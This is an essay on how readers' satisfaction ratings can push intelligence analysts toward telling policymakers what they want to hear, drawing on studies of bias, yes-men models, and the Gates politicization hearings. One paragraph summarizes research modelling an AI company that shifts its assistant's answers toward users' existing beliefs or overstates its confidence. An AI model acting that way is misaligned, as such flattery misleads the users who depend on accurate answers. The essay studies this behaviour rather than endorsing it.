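Experts show the effect too. In *Publication Prejudices*, Mahoney (1977) asked 75 reviewers for an academic journal to judge manuscripts that described identical procedures but reported different results. The reviewers were strongly biased against results that contradicted their own views, and they also agreed poorly with one another. In *The Influence of Prior Beliefs on Scientific Judgments of Evidence Quality*, Koehler (1993) found a similar effect among scientists. It was larger for general judgments of quality than for specific questions, such as whether the researchers had randomized properly. Most questions on intelligence feedback forms are of the general kind.

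This is partly because people look harder for faults in what they disbelieve. Edwards and a colleague (1996) found that people spend longer on arguments against their beliefs and judge those arguments weaker. In *Evaluating Scientific Research in the Context of Prior Belief*, Masnick and Zimmerman asked 94 people to predict a study's outcome before they read it. Those who predicted correctly rated the method more highly and found the results more important and more interesting. An official who calls a report "insightful" may likewise be responding to a conclusion they expected.

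It is sometimes reasonable for policymakers to rate a report lower because it disagrees with them. *Biases in the Interpretation and Use of Research Results* (MacCoun, 1998), a review of this research, notes that "not all biases are normatively proscribed", meaning that some are compatible with good reasoning. Suppose an official has good grounds for being 90 percent sure that a foreign government will survive the year. Half of the reports come from careful analysts, who are right 80 percent of the time, and half come from careless ones, whose predictions are effectively coin tosses. A careful analyst will predict the government's fall 26 percent of the time (18 percent by mistake and 8 percent correctly), and a careless one will predict it 50 percent of the time. So when a report predicts a fall, the chance that a careful analyst wrote it is 26 in 76, or about 34 percent. When a report predicts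 survival, the chance is about 60 percent.

This official would be right to put more trust in the report they agree with. But the rating would mostly reflect what the official already believed, which the agency could have found out by asking. The rating is also least reliable when the official is wrong, which is when an accurate report could do the most good.

An official might give an unwelcome report a poor rating and still change his or her mind because of it. The students in 1979 did say that reading the mixed evidence had pushed them further toward their original views, but every student had read one study on each side, so there was no other group to compare them with. Guess and Coppock randomly varied how many studies people read on each side. By the corrected figures in *Errata On Guess and Coppock (2020)*, each study against the death penalty lowered supporters' approval of it by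 about a third of a point on a seven-point scale. Across three experiments, on gun control, the minimum wage and the death penalty, Guess and Coppock found no evidence that unwelcome information backfired.

The death-penalty experiments involved people with no responsibility for the policy. Danish city councilors are closer to the readers of intelligence, because they decide how to provide schools, roads and care for the elderly. In a 2014 survey experiment, councilors saw figures on how many parents were satisfied with each of two schools. They had to work out the satisfaction rates, 84 percent and 75 percent, from raw numbers. When the schools were called A and B, about three-quarters of the councilors picked the better one, and their politics made no difference. When the labels were "public" and "private", the answers depended on which kind of service the councilors favored. In this experiment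 and a similar one about road maintenance, the researchers estimated that 84 to 98 percent of councilors answered correctly when the figures best fitted their views, compared with 38 to 61 percent when the figures most contradicted them.

The researchers assigned the labels at random, so we can be fairly confident that the labels caused the difference. Adding more figures did not reduce the difference. In another experiment, about care for the elderly, some councilors learned beforehand that they would have to defend their answer to someone who disagreed, and their views affected their answers even more. An agency that responds to a bad rating by adding evidence, or by asking the official to explain the rating, may not get a fairer one.

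The comparison has limits, because the councilors answered a quick question about invented figures, while an official may know a subject well and face consequences for getting it wrong. Davis recalls a prominent official who likened policymakers to surgeons, who don't last long if they ignore what they find when they cut the patient open. Several of the harshest critics in OMB's interviews had also obtained reports by Team B, a group of outside experts who wrote a rival assessment of Soviet forces for the CIA in 1976, and valued the alternative views even where they didn't fully believe them. Others praised the DIA's "steadfastness" while the government was reconsidering the B-1 bomber, although OMB did not record whether they had agreed with the DIA's conclusions. So agreement is one of several influences on a rating, and nobody has measured how much it affects ratings of intelligence.

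### What ratings by students and patients show

No public study appears to have compared policymakers' ratings of intelligence reports with the accuracy of the same reports. OMB's interviewers asked about checks on past intelligence, but its report gives no answers to that question. We therefore don't know how closely, if at all, satisfaction follows accuracy in intelligence. Researchers have measured both satisfaction and results in teaching and medicine.

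Carrell and West (2010), in *Does Professor Quality Matter?*, studied the US Air Force Academy, which randomly assigns students to professors in its required courses. Everyone in a course follows the same syllabus and takes the same exams, and many students go on to required courses that build on the first. Professors whose students did well in the first course tended to get better ratings from them, but those students tended to do worse in the later courses. One possible explanation is that some professors prepared students for the exam while others taught the subject more thoroughly, which was harder for students at the time.

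Random assignment makes this unusually strong evidence that professors affected how their students did later, because the better students could not choose the popular professors. It doesn't prove that trying to please students caused the harm, since nobody randomly assigned professors to be pleasing or demanding. The closest parallel with intelligence is timing, because officials, like students, usually give their ratings before the results are known. Students at least take a next course, where their grades reveal a weak foundation.

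The medical evidence is more mixed. *The Cost of Satisfaction* (Fenton et al., 2012) used a national survey of about 52,000 American adults, with records of later deaths for about 36,000 of them. After adjusting for differences in health and other characteristics, it found that the most satisfied quarter of patients had a 26 percent higher death rate than the least satisfied quarter. The most satisfied patients also spent more on health care and prescription drugs. The study can't establish that doctors harmed patients by giving them what they wanted. Seriously ill people may get more attention from their doctors and be more grateful for it, and the adjustment may not fully account for how ill they were.

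Glickman and colleagues (2010) found the opposite pattern in *Patient Satisfaction and Its Relationship With Clinical Quality and Inpatient Mortality in Acute Myocardial Infarction*, a study of heart attack patients at 25 American hospitals. Hospitals with more satisfied patients had lower death rates. This study was also observational, so it can't show that satisfaction, or whatever produced it, saved lives. But the two results can both be true. A nurse who responds quickly to a heart attack patient pleases the patient and may also prevent a death, while a doctor who prescribes an unnecessary drug because a patient asked for it may please the patient and do harm.

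An analyst who answers a question promptly and explains the evidence clearly is likely to please the policymaker and improve the decision. But the policymaker's satisfaction is probably a misleading measure of the analysis when the accurate answer is one they don't want.

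## Why do satisfaction ratings reward analysts for agreeing with the reader?

Analysts see how readers react to their reports and can change how they write the next one. If readers tend to give higher ratings to reports they agree with, an analyst who wants good ratings has a reason to agree with them. The reader doesn't have to ask for this, or even notice it. Economist Canice Prendergast's *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (1993) describes the same problem in firms, where workers gain by conforming to a supervisor's views if their rewards depend on the supervisor's judgment.

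### How rewarding good work produces yes-men

Robin Hanson, another economist, explains the model in *Why Yes Men*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias. A boss wants to know some quantity, such as how many missiles a rival country has. An employee can estimate it, and does so more accurately with more work. The boss can't observe the work but has a rough estimate already. If nobody will ever learn the true number, the boss can judge the employee's answer only against that rough estimate, and so pays more when the two are close.

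This scheme makes sense if the employee doesn't know what the boss thinks. The boss's estimate has some connection with the truth, so the best way for the employee to get close to it is to find the truth. But once the employee gets a hint of the boss's opinion, the answer that earns the most is the best guess of what the boss thinks, which may differ from the best guess of how many missiles there are.

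Some invented numbers show how far apart the two can be. Suppose an analyst's evidence points to 100 missiles, with a typical error of 10. The official's own estimate has a typical error of 20. The analyst overhears a remark suggesting that the official's figure is 140, though such remarks are typically off by about 22. The official does know something, so an honest analyst should move a little, to 104. An analyst who wants the reward should write 120. (If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the honest analyst gives the remark a weight of 10² ÷ (10² + 20² + 22²), or about 10 percent. The reward-seeking analyst gives it (10² + 20²) divided by the same total, or about 51 percent.)

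If the official is instead less well informed, with a typical error of 40, the remark deserves less weight and the honest answer falls to 102. But the analyst's evidence is now a worse guide to what the official thinks, so the answer that earns the highest rating rises to 131. The officials who most need correcting therefore influence the report most. They also can't subtract the flattery, because they don't know what the analyst overheard, and a report of 131 could have come from an analyst whose evidence pointed to 131.

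A larger reward increases both effort and conformity. The analyst works harder on the missiles, because good evidence still helps in predicting the official's figure. But the analyst also has more to gain from finding out what the official thinks, and one who would never shade a number for a small bonus might do it for a large one. With no reward, the analyst has no reason to shade anything but also less reason to work. Prendergast concluded that firms may sometimes do best to avoid incentive pay to keep workers honest.

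Hanson's main criticism of this model is that it implies bosses should hide their opinions until the report is in, whereas real bosses with yes-men usually make their opinions clear. Perhaps they want to show who is in charge, or perhaps their own bosses judge them by whether their subordinates agree with them. Policymakers also make their opinions clear because they have to win support for their policies. Paul Pillar spent 28 years at the CIA and was the senior US intelligence officer for the Middle East and South Asia from 2000 to 2005. In *The Perils of Politicization* (2010), he writes that intelligence officers learn what policymakers want to hear mostly from public statements, as any attentive citizen could.

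Economists disagree about whether an organization has to choose between effort and honesty. Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000), in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, argued that a well-designed contract could get both. Häfner and Taylor (2022), in *On young Turks and yes men*, found that rewarding an adviser for doing research also tempts them to misreport how strong the findings are. In their model, the adviser overstates the findings when a project is expensive and understates them when it is cheap, so the distortion needn't always be toward caution. A feedback form with a few boxes to tick is much cruder than the contracts in either paper, and it's hard to see how an agency could use one to get both effort and honesty.

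### How often must the truth come back?

Readers of intelligence sometimes learn the right answer, which nobody in Prendergast's problem ever does. A second invented example shows roughly how often they would have to learn it for honesty to get analysts better ratings than agreeing with the reader does.

Suppose an analyst thinks there is a probability *p* that the reader is wrong about something, such as whether a foreign government will survive the year. The analyst can say so or agree with the reader. In a share *q* of cases, the reader learns the truth before rating the report and is satisfied if the report was right. In all other cases, the reader is satisfied only if the report agreed with them.

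An honest report then satisfies the reader only if the reader is wrong and finds out in time, which has probability *pq*. A report that agrees with the reader satisfies them in every other case, with probability 1 − *pq*. The honest report gets the better rating only if *pq* is greater than 1 − *pq*, which requires *q* to be greater than 1/(2*p*).

| Analyst's confidence that the reader is wrong (*p*) | Honesty satisfies, if the truth comes back in 20% of cases | Agreement satisfies, if the truth comes back in 20% of cases | How often the truth must come back for honesty to pay |
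|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 12% | 88% | over 83% |
| 70% | 14% | 86% | over 71% |
| 90% | 18% | 82% | over 56% |
| 100% | 20% | 80% | over 50% |

Even an analyst who is certain the reader is wrong can expect a better rating for disagreeing only if the truth is known before the rating in more than half of cases. That might be true of reports on yesterday's events, but probably not of most forecasts, because officials usually rate them before the outcome is known.

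The example ignores the fact that many officials can appreciate a good argument against their own view. Suppose a reader who hasn't learned the truth is still satisfied by half of the reports that disagree. For honesty to earn better ratings, the reader then has to learn the truth in about 56 percent of cases if the analyst is 70 percent sure, and in about 38 percent if the analyst is 90 percent sure. If the reader liked disagreement as much as agreement, honesty would earn better ratings even if the reader learned the truth only occasionally.

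But the example is too generous in another respect, because it assumes that the truth comes out equally often whatever the analyst wrote. People have less reason to look into a report that tells them what they expected. If a reader checks every unwelcome report before rating it, an analyst who is 70 percent sure the reader is wrong still gets better ratings by agreeing, unless the reader also checks at least 43 percent of the welcome reports.

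*AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (Cheng and Reshidi, 2026) models an adviser, an AI company, that wants its assistant to seem as reliable as advertised. Agreement is not rewarded in itself. If users check surprising answers sufficiently more often than expected ones, the company does best by shifting some answers toward what the user already believed. If users check every answer at the same rate, it does best by exaggerating, because well-informed sources tend to give bolder answers and the company wants to look well informed.

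The company in the model commits in advance to a policy that the user knows, so an intelligence analyst's position is somewhat different. Still, the result suggests that a reader who doesn't want flattery can encourage it just by being more suspicious of bad news. It also suggests that analysts who want to look well informed might sometimes overstate how much they disagree.

### How a report changes without an order

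Pillar thinks direct pressure from policymakers accounts for only a small part of politicization. Such pressure is uncommon and often fails, partly because it breaks the rules so plainly that analysts feel entitled to resist it. Much more politicization comes from analysts' awareness of what policymakers would welcome. People at every level of an intelligence service measure success by whether policymakers appreciate and use their work, and they prize compliments from senior officials. In Pillar's experience, such compliments are "highly correlated" with how far a report seems to support current policy. This is one practitioner's impression, though it is based on decades of experience.

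Even a weak pull toward agreement can distort analysis, because the evidence on many intelligence questions doesn't point firmly either way. In August 1964, analysts at the National Security Agency had to decide from intercepted messages whether North Vietnamese boats had attacked two American destroyers. A historian at the agency later called the question an "analytic coin toss". The Johnson administration wanted to declare that an attack had happened, the analysts concluded that it had, and later research suggests they were wrong. Nobody can prove from one such case that the administration's wishes tipped the judgment. But if analysts decide even slightly more than half of the close calls the way the reader wants, the reader will gradually get a false picture of the world.

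Analysts can also change how a judgment sounds without changing the judgment itself. One might write that a campaign against insurgents is succeeding except in the north, and another that it is failing except in the south. Both sentences could describe the same situation, but an official who needs good news will like the first one better. Analysts can adjust how confident they sound, too. Changing "likely" to "very likely" in a welcome report will probably annoy nobody at the time, and adding "possibly" to an unwelcome one makes it easier to accept. Pillar considers presentation especially prone to politicization, because analysts can satisfy the policymaker and still feel that they have kept their underlying judgment.

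Omission can do more damage. During the Vietnam War, US military commanders were determined to keep the official estimate of enemy strength below a certain figure. The agencies eventually agreed to leave out some militias that intelligence officers had wanted to count. The footnotes and back pages gave a fuller picture, but most people would rely on the lower total. The military applied direct pressure here, but an analyst who merely expected trouble over a high number could have made the same omission.

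Managers inside the agency review a report before it reaches any official. Pillar describes managers who ask harder questions about drafts that will annoy policymakers, demand more proof for them and send them back more often. Each question may well improve the draft, but the review is biased because managers let welcome drafts through more easily. After a few rounds, an analyst learns to tone down an unwelcome paper before submitting it, or decides to write about something else.

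The choice of subject matters because an agency can investigate only a small fraction of the questions it could ask. If an official keeps asking for evidence of one threat, analysts will produce a stack of reports about it. Even if every report is accurate, the official may conclude from the size of the stack that "there really must be something there", forgetting that their own requests produced it. An agency that counts requests as a sign of satisfaction will take the same stack as proof that it is serving the official well.

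Ratings can also change what an agency writes even if everyone involved is honest and no analyst changes a word. Suppose 50 analysts share an official's view and 50 don't, and good ratings make the first group twice as likely to win promotion. Two-thirds of the new managers will then share the official's view. Those managers will review the next generation's drafts, and some of the analysts who don't share it may get tired of the extra questions and leave.

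### What happened to analysts whose forecasts could be scored

No public study appears to have followed intelligence analysts' careers and scored their judgments to see whether those who agree with their readers get promoted faster. Better data exist for financial analysts at brokerage firms, who predict companies' earnings, because anyone can compare their predictions with the figures the companies later publish. In *Analyzing the Analysts*, Hong and Kubik (2003) followed about 12,000 of these analysts at about 600 firms from 1983 to 2000.

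They couldn't see what the analysts earned, so they tracked their moves between the ten most prestigious firms and the rest. They compared each analyst's accuracy with that of others forecasting the same companies, and measured optimism by how often the analyst's forecast was above the consensus.

Extremely accurate analysts were about 52 percent more likely than others to move up to a prestigious firm, and extremely inaccurate ones were about 62 percent more likely to move down. But among analysts of similar accuracy, the most optimistic were about 90 percent more likely to move up and 38 percent less likely to move down. In an average year, fewer than 3 percent of experienced analysts at the less prestigious firms moved up, so an increase of 90 percent brings the figure to about 5 percent.

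The most relevant result for intelligence concerns analysts who covered companies whose shares their own firm was helping to sell, which gave the firm a strong interest in good news about those companies. Poor accuracy raised these analysts' chance of a move down by less than it did for other analysts, and optimism protected them more, although these estimates are less certain than the main ones. Accuracy also seems to have counted for less during the stock boom of the late 1990s. So an organization can reward accuracy in general and still relax the standard where it has a stake in the answer.

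The study doesn't prove that firms promoted analysts for being optimistic. Optimistic analysts might also have been better at winning clients or more ambitious about changing jobs. And an optimistic forecast pleases an employer who profits from rising share prices, which isn't quite the same as agreeing with a reader's opinion. Hong and Kubik find it plausible that firms rewarded optimism for commercial reasons, and mention a much-discussed case at Merrill Lynch. Jonathan Cohen, who relied on valuation models and couldn't accept technology companies' optimistic numbers, left the firm. Merrill then hired Henry Blodget, who was willing to follow those numbers.

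An intelligence agency earns no commission when an official likes a report, so its analysts probably feel less pressure to agree with their readers than brokerage analysts did. But a brokerage firm that wanted to reward accuracy could check its analysts' track records. Intelligence managers seldom have such records, so readers' opinions may be some of the clearest evidence they have when comparing two analysts.

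Ke and Yu (2006) examined a different motive, access to information. They found that patterns in financial analysts' biased forecasts were consistent with trying to please company managers to gain better access to private information, whether or not the analyst's firm had an investment banking business. Intelligence analysts need access too. Officials who feel that an analyst doesn't support them can stop inviting the analyst to meetings, and the analyst then knows less about what they need. An analyst who softens one paper to keep being invited may sincerely believe that the access will improve the next ten.

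### Would analysts really gain by agreeing?

Richard Kerr, the acting Director of Central Intelligence, gave a good reason for doubt in 1991, when senators were considering Robert Gates for the permanent job. Kerr said he wouldn't know for whom to twist the analysis, because "there is no agreement across our customer line about what the answers are". *Nomination of Robert M. Gates to Be Director of Central Intelligence* (Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, 1991) also records similar testimony from Douglas MacEachin, who had run the CIA's office of Soviet analysis and found it almost impossible to issue an estimate on a major Soviet question without crossing somebody important.

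This objection is strong for reports with many readers. If ten officials split evenly on a question and the agency weighs their ratings equally, agreeing with either side pleases five people, so the analyst might as well write what the evidence supports. But if they split seven to three, siding with the majority earns a better average. Agencies also don't weigh readers equally. The President's Daily Brief has few readers, and the president matters far more than the rest. Analysts who write for a single office or answer one official's request know quite well whom they would have to please. And when readers disagree, an analyst may be tempted to write something so vague that none of them objects.

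Kerr's testimony also offers some support for the other side. He told the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence that the CIA had sometimes made a point so often that if it made it again, "we're going to lose a policymaker", meaning the official would stop paying attention. It can be sensible to stop repeating something a reader has already heard, but here the reader's impatience, rather than new evidence, determines what goes into the next report. Kerr had also taken calls from very senior officials who thought the agency's analysis was wrong and was hurting policy. He said that such calls were rare and the pressure was easy to withstand, though it was presumably easier for the agency's top officials than for an analyst in a first job.

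Another objection is that accuracy is rewarded in the long run. Research directors at brokerage firms defended their own industry by arguing that investors stop listening to an analyst who keeps getting things wrong, so a firm that wants influence has to value good forecasts. Hong and Kubik's results partly support this argument. Officials surely remember some spectacular successes and failures too, and they may listen to an analyst known for independence when they wouldn't listen to a flatterer.

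But analysts earn a reputation for accuracy only if somebody keeps track of their forecasts. An official may leave government before a forecast comes due, the analyst may have moved to another subject, and US evaluators normally leave accuracy out of their tradecraft scores. In the meantime, readers may reasonably trust a source more for confirming what they already believed. Gentzkow and Shapiro showed in 2006, in work that Cheng and Reshidi summarize, that a source that cares only about seeming competent therefore has a reason to conform to the reader's beliefs.

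Concern for reputation can also lead people to disagree. Kim and Ryu argue in *Yes-Men and No-Men* that people sometimes defy an instruction to show that they have good information of their own. Doing so probably takes some job security. An earlier study by Hong, Kubik and a colleague found that young financial analysts made fewer bold forecasts than older ones and were more likely to leave the profession after making them.

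A good record can be slow to help analysts, as the experience of John McCone, President Kennedy's Director of Central Intelligence, suggests. An estimate that the Soviet Union was unlikely to put missiles in Cuba had damaged McCone's standing at the White House. A few months later, analysts sent him a pessimistic draft on Vietnam, which the administration would not have welcomed. McCone told them to take account of more optimistic officials, and they revised it. According to Pillar, the first draft proved right, and McCone apologized and promised not to interfere in that way again. The analysts' reputation recovered within months, but policymakers had received the wrong estimate in the meantime.

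The objection I find hardest to answer from the evidence is that readers' ratings seldom decide an analyst's pay or promotion.

Kerr told the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence how the CIA chose senior staff for cash awards. An immediate supervisor made a recommendation, a panel ranked the candidates, the head of the directorate usually followed the ranking, and the director rarely changed the result. Policymakers had no vote at any stage. If junior analysts' promotions work in a similar way, the incentive is much weaker than in the invented examples above, where only the rating matters.

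There may be a good reason to keep readers out of these decisions. In *Favoritism in Organizations*, Prendergast and Topel (1993) argue that firms respond to supervisors' favoritism partly by tying pay less closely to performance and using bureaucratic procedures to decide rewards. Those procedures sometimes reward the wrong person, but employees gain less by pleasing any one individual.

Having supervisors and panels evaluate analysts doesn't remove the incentive completely, because they also want policymakers to value the agency's work, and they hear which papers policymakers liked. Melvin Goodman, a former CIA analyst who testified against Gates, said that analysts who wanted to advance had to follow management's "intelligence line". Other witnesses disputed that account. But if a manager favors the papers that officials praised, an analyst's career can depend on readers' opinions even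 though no reader formally evaluates the analyst.

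## Where does serving policymakers end and pleasing them begin?

A manager who favors papers that officials praised may be rewarding useful work or agreement, and intelligence officers have never settled where one becomes the other. In October 1991 the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence took up the charge that Robert Gates, as head of analysis at the CIA and later its deputy director, had slanted reports to suit the Reagan administration. People disagreed about whether the same conduct was skewing intelligence or effective management review. The committee's staff had conducted more than 80 interviews, but its chairman, David Boren, said that senators lacked "even a consensus of opinion on a definition" of politicization.

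The phrase "politicization of intelligence" began appearing in English-language books in the 1970s and became much more common in the 1980s, according to Warner's *Politicization and Advantage* (2019). In 1992 Congress amended the law to say that analysis should be "independent of political considerations", wording that every witness who had testified the year before could have accepted.

### What the witnesses meant by politicization

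Melvin Goodman, Gates's main accuser, told the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence that politicization was the "systematic slanting of analysis to serve policy interests", and listed five forms of it. Managers could impose judgments that the evidence didn't support, suppress intelligence that didn't fit the policy, or manipulate the process analysts used to reach their conclusions. They could also misuse the Directorate of Operations, the CIA's spying arm, to influence analysts, or manage personnel so that the staff responded to policy interests.

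The last item makes Goodman's list unusually broad, because an agency could politicize its work through promotions alone, without anyone changing a draft. But some of the other items are hard to distinguish from ordinary management. An analyst whose boss gives a question to a second team may well feel the boss manipulated the process, when the boss may simply think the first team was wrong.

Kay Oliver, an analyst in the CIA's Soviet office who had co-written a paper that Goodman criticized, objected that the list dwelt too much on senior managers. She proposed defining politicization as "the deliberate suppression or distortion of intelligence information and assessments" to serve a policy agenda. Anyone could do that, including an analyst who slanted an assessment to offset what he or she saw as the administration's mistakes. Oliver's definition is fairer about who can be guilty, but the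 word "deliberate" excludes people who sincerely believe their slanted conclusions, and perhaps also those who have softened so many drafts that they no longer notice.

Richard Kerr, the acting director, wanted proof of deliberate efforts to change analysts' conclusions to suit a policy. He said that in his career nobody had ever told him what to write. Kerr's standard gives an investigator specific things to look for, such as an altered draft, a memo or a witness. But an agency could pass even if every analyst privately guessed what would please policymakers and wrote that.

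Jennifer Glaudemans, a former analyst in the Soviet office, thought that something like this had happened. She compared politicization to fog, which nobody can hold or nail to a wall but still affects how people behave. She and several colleagues considered self-censorship the most serious form, with analysts and managers softening or dropping judgments because of how they expected the CIA's senior managers to react. Glaudemans didn't claim that Gates had politicized every Soviet issue, but she argued that occasional slanting was enough to encourage self-censorship, because everyone could see what happened to other people's papers. Analysts also knew from public statements what Gates and his boss, William Casey, thought about Soviet policy in the Third World. And they heard colleagues called "soft on the Soviets" in an agency that tested its staff's loyalty with lie detectors.

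Other people from the office described the effects in sworn statements. Wayne Limberg, a former branch chief, said he more than once had to persuade analysts to write a paper because they were convinced that "Gates will never let it out". He said the analysts turned from current events to long-term research because it was safer. John Hibbits wrote that managers, and eventually analysts, learned what the front office would approve. Carolyn Ekedahl wrote that the directorate had come to base its analysis on how senior managers and officials would probably react.

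These accounts from both managers and analysts support one another, but they all come from one office that was in open conflict with its bosses. Oliver worked there too and blamed the accusers for the bad atmosphere. Graham Fuller, formerly the senior intelligence officer for the Near East and South Asia, thought the office viewed Soviet aims in the Third World too kindly and needed challenging.

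Self-censorship is also hard to distinguish from learning, because in both cases analysts change their work in anticipation of a reaction. If an analyst stops writing thin papers because he or she expects a demanding manager to reject them, that is a good result. Such a change becomes politicization only if analysts drop papers because of what the papers conclude.

Harold Ford, who had about 40 years of experience in intelligence, defined politicization by contrast with how older CIA officers had worked. He said they had followed the evidence and told policymakers candidly where it led, whether or not policymakers liked it. Their aim was to enlighten policymakers about "the true shape of the world, not to please them".

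Analysts often serve and please policymakers at the same time, because the truth is sometimes welcome. A reader's satisfaction therefore doesn't show which the analyst was trying to do. Ford's contrast suggests asking whether the analyst would have written the same paper if the reader had hoped for the opposite answer. That question applies to direct orders, vagueness and flattery, but it is hard to answer because nobody can see what the analyst would have written for a different reader.

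### Why an accused manager can never be fully cleared

Douglas MacEachin, who had run the Soviet office, told the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence that a charge of politicization was "right out of Franz Kafka". An inspector general might report finding no evidence for the charge, he said, but would never announce that the accused was absolved. He described the accused as "charged but not indicted" and "ostensibly acquitted".

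Serving policymakers is hard to distinguish from pleasing them partly because the same edit can be good management or politicization, depending on the motive, and a manager's comments on the draft would look the same in either case. MacEachin thought managers had a duty to satisfy themselves that they could stand behind a judgment. If important readers violently disagreed with it, the paper had to show very carefully why their view didn't fit the evidence. This advice is sensible, but following it is likely to produce the uneven scrutiny of drafts that Pillar described.

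Another difficulty is that a paper nobody wrote leaves no evidence. Gates testified that internal reviews repeatedly found analysts who perceived politicization but never found slanted products. When he asked analysts whether anyone had distorted their work, the answer was "virtually always no", though they had heard of it happening in the next branch over. These answers are consistent with a false rumor, but analysts who censored themselves might say the same thing, because a boss has no reason to distort a draft that the analyst has already softened.

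The definition of politicization largely determines who wins the argument. An accused manager can't disprove the charge if the term covers a general atmosphere of pressure, but an accuser can rarely prove it if only deliberate changes count. Glaudemans acknowledged that there was little on paper to support her side. An agency that kept its drafts could check whether papers with unwelcome conclusions went through more rounds of review than equally good papers with welcome ones. A clear difference over a few hundred papers would be evidence of bias, even if every edit had a respectable explanation. The comparison wouldn't reveal anyone's motive or count the papers that analysts had decided not to write.

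### Packaging and judging

Richard Betts, a leading scholar of intelligence, drew a more practical line in *Enemies of Intelligence*. According to Warner, Betts accepts that intelligence should be political in the sense of addressing the questions politicians are arguing about. Analysts should present their work so that it engages policymakers' concerns, but policy preferences "must never determine intelligence judgments".

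According to a review of the book in The American Interest (2007), without such packaging analysts choose questions that interest them or seem safe, such as "whither Germany?", which policymakers almost never ask. The reviewer repeats the political scientist Robert Jervis's remark that it is easy to keep intelligence pure "when it is irrelevant".

Betts's line is clear in many everyday cases. Putting the official's decision in the opening sentence and answering the question he or she asked are both packaging. The line is less clear when presentation affects what the reader believes, as with the campaign that is "succeeding except in the north". A reasonable rule would be that packaging may change how quickly the reader understands the assessment, but not what he or she concludes from it.

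### When the bias is the analysts' own

The unwelcome influence described so far has come from above, which writers on intelligence call top-down politicization. They use "bottom-up" for distortion that begins with analysts. The labels don't fit every case, since an analyst who volunteers a flattering judgment has started the distortion but is responding to someone else's wishes. Warner finds that scholars have paid little attention to bottom-up politicization and that nobody knows how common it is. One of the best-documented American cases concerns Sihanoukville, a port in Cambodia.

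From late 1966, Chinese weapons passed through the port on their way to communist forces in South Vietnam. In *Good Questions, Wrong Answers*, a CIA history of the episode, Ahern (2004) traces how the agency's economic analysts underestimated this traffic for years. They believed that most supplies came overland, down the Ho Chi Minh Trail. They were sure that Cambodia's ruler, Prince Sihanouk, wouldn't risk his country's neutrality, and that North Vietnam wouldn't depend on someone so changeable. US military intelligence in Vietnam gave higher figures, and Mobley (2025) finds in *Analytic Tug-of-War* that these were closer to the truth. In March 1970 Cambodian officers overthrew Sihanouk, and one of them soon gave the CIA the shipping records.

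Ahern thinks the analysts had good reasons at first. Some early reports described arms shipments two years before there were any, and the circumstantial case for the overland route was persuasive. But as better reports arrived, the analysts kept finding fault with them, while accepting that large deliveries came overland even though they had almost no reports of any.

Policy preferences made this worse. Some analysts believed that the US military was eager to attack Cambodia and that expanding the war would be a disaster. One member of a team that reviewed the question in 1968 felt he had a "mandate" to support the overland theory, and did not think the new information from the team's trip to South Vietnam was worth including in the report. He said he had acted from conviction, not pressure from above. Another participant sensed a "subliminal reluctance" among colleagues to see the war spread.

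President Nixon told his intelligence advisers that the CIA might have deliberately played down the port of Sihanoukville, and that people who did such things should be fired. CIA director Richard Helms avoided a purge, but for some time afterwards the White House would ask "What about Sihanoukville?" whenever the CIA disagreed with the Pentagon.

This was not politicization by Kerr's standard, because nobody made the analysts change their conclusions. Oliver had analysts like these in mind, but a subliminal reluctance is hardly deliberate. Goodman's five forms are mostly things managers do. Ford would presumably have counted it, since the analysts didn't follow the evidence where it led. Davis's 1995 definition in *Defining the Analytic Mission* would also count it, because it covers analysts who let their own policy views skew the evidence "with or without awareness". But under such a broad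 definition, almost any mistake that happens to suit the analyst's politics starts to look like misconduct.

The case also shows why an unhappy reader shouldn't be taken as a sign of an analyst's integrity. The analysts had annoyed the military for years and were wrong, so they would have deserved a low satisfaction rating from the generals.

### The case for working closely with policymakers

Davis, who had served in the CIA's analytic directorate and taught workshops there, argued that analysts can serve the country only through the officials who make policy. Even an objective paper achieves nothing if those officials see no use for it. Some former officials said on the record that they hadn't read certain CIA products because they thought they would lose nothing by not knowing what was in them. One was spending more than 60 hours a week on a negotiation when the agency sent an article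 recounting the week's events. "I am the story," the official complained, asking to hear something new. An analyst who had talked to this official could have avoided the mistake.

Davis borrowed MacEachin's comparison of the analyst to a football scout. The scout's job is to study the opponent so that the coach can make a better plan, not to predict the final score. A scout who never speaks to the coach won't know which parts of the opponent's game matter. Davis took this quite far, arguing that if a president insists on a policy that analysts think will probably fail, they must say so and then help improve its chances.

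Good relations also give intelligence officers a chance to suggest what policymakers should be asking, as FPRI's *Fixing the Facts or Missing the Mark* (2011) points out. In Davis's experience, close professional ties encouraged frankness, not "analysis to please". This seems plausible because people often take bad news better from someone they trust. But Davis was generalizing from personal experience, and an analyst who has slowly come to share an official's outlook would probably also describe the relationship as frank.

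The 1988 survey gave this side its best evidence, because the Reagan officials most often asked for better service. *Surveying Intelligence Consumers* concluded that analysts should spend close to a third of their time keeping up with the policy process by talking to officials, attending important congressional hearings, and studying the government's agenda and "the interests and personalities of consumers". It also recommended that managers spend less time reviewing papers and more time out of the office with readers, and that every official at or above the assistant secretary level have an intelligence liaison officer, as every battalion commander already did.

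The author admitted that these changes carried real risks:

- Policymakers might co-opt analysts into making policy.
- Customers' agendas would take up more of the agencies' time, leaving them less freedom.
- Managers would know less about what their analysts were producing and have less control over it.
- Consumers' judgments of quality would matter more and "would loom much larger in career development".

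The author thought the risks were worth taking, on the grounds that American power was in relative decline and the country could no longer withstand as many mistakes. That is a reason to value better support, but it doesn't show how large the risks were. The last risk is especially serious because it would strengthen the incentive to agree with the reader. It also seems avoidable, since analysts could spend a third of their week finding out what officials need while someone else judged the quality of their papers.

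### Is irrelevance the bigger danger?

Several groups of experts took up the argument after the Cold War, and Davis (2002) reviews their reports in *Improving CIA Analytic Performance*. In 1996 a task force of the Twentieth Century Fund, a research foundation, found that policymakers outside the Pentagon too often considered intelligence analysis unreliable, unhelpful or irrelevant. The agencies were losing readers to the news media, think tanks and officials' own staffs. The task force wanted less separation between intelligence and policy, and admired the British system, in which policy officials take part in every step of an assessment, from writing to approval. The task force relied on high analytic standards to prevent politicization.

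A Council on Foreign Relations task force called irrelevance "arguably" a bigger problem than politicization. It proposed that intelligence officers be required to work in a policy office before reaching the senior ranks. A commission set up by Congress and led by Harold Brown, a former defense secretary, also considered irrelevance the greater danger. It agreed with a witness who said that an analyst in no danger of being politicized was "probably not doing his job".

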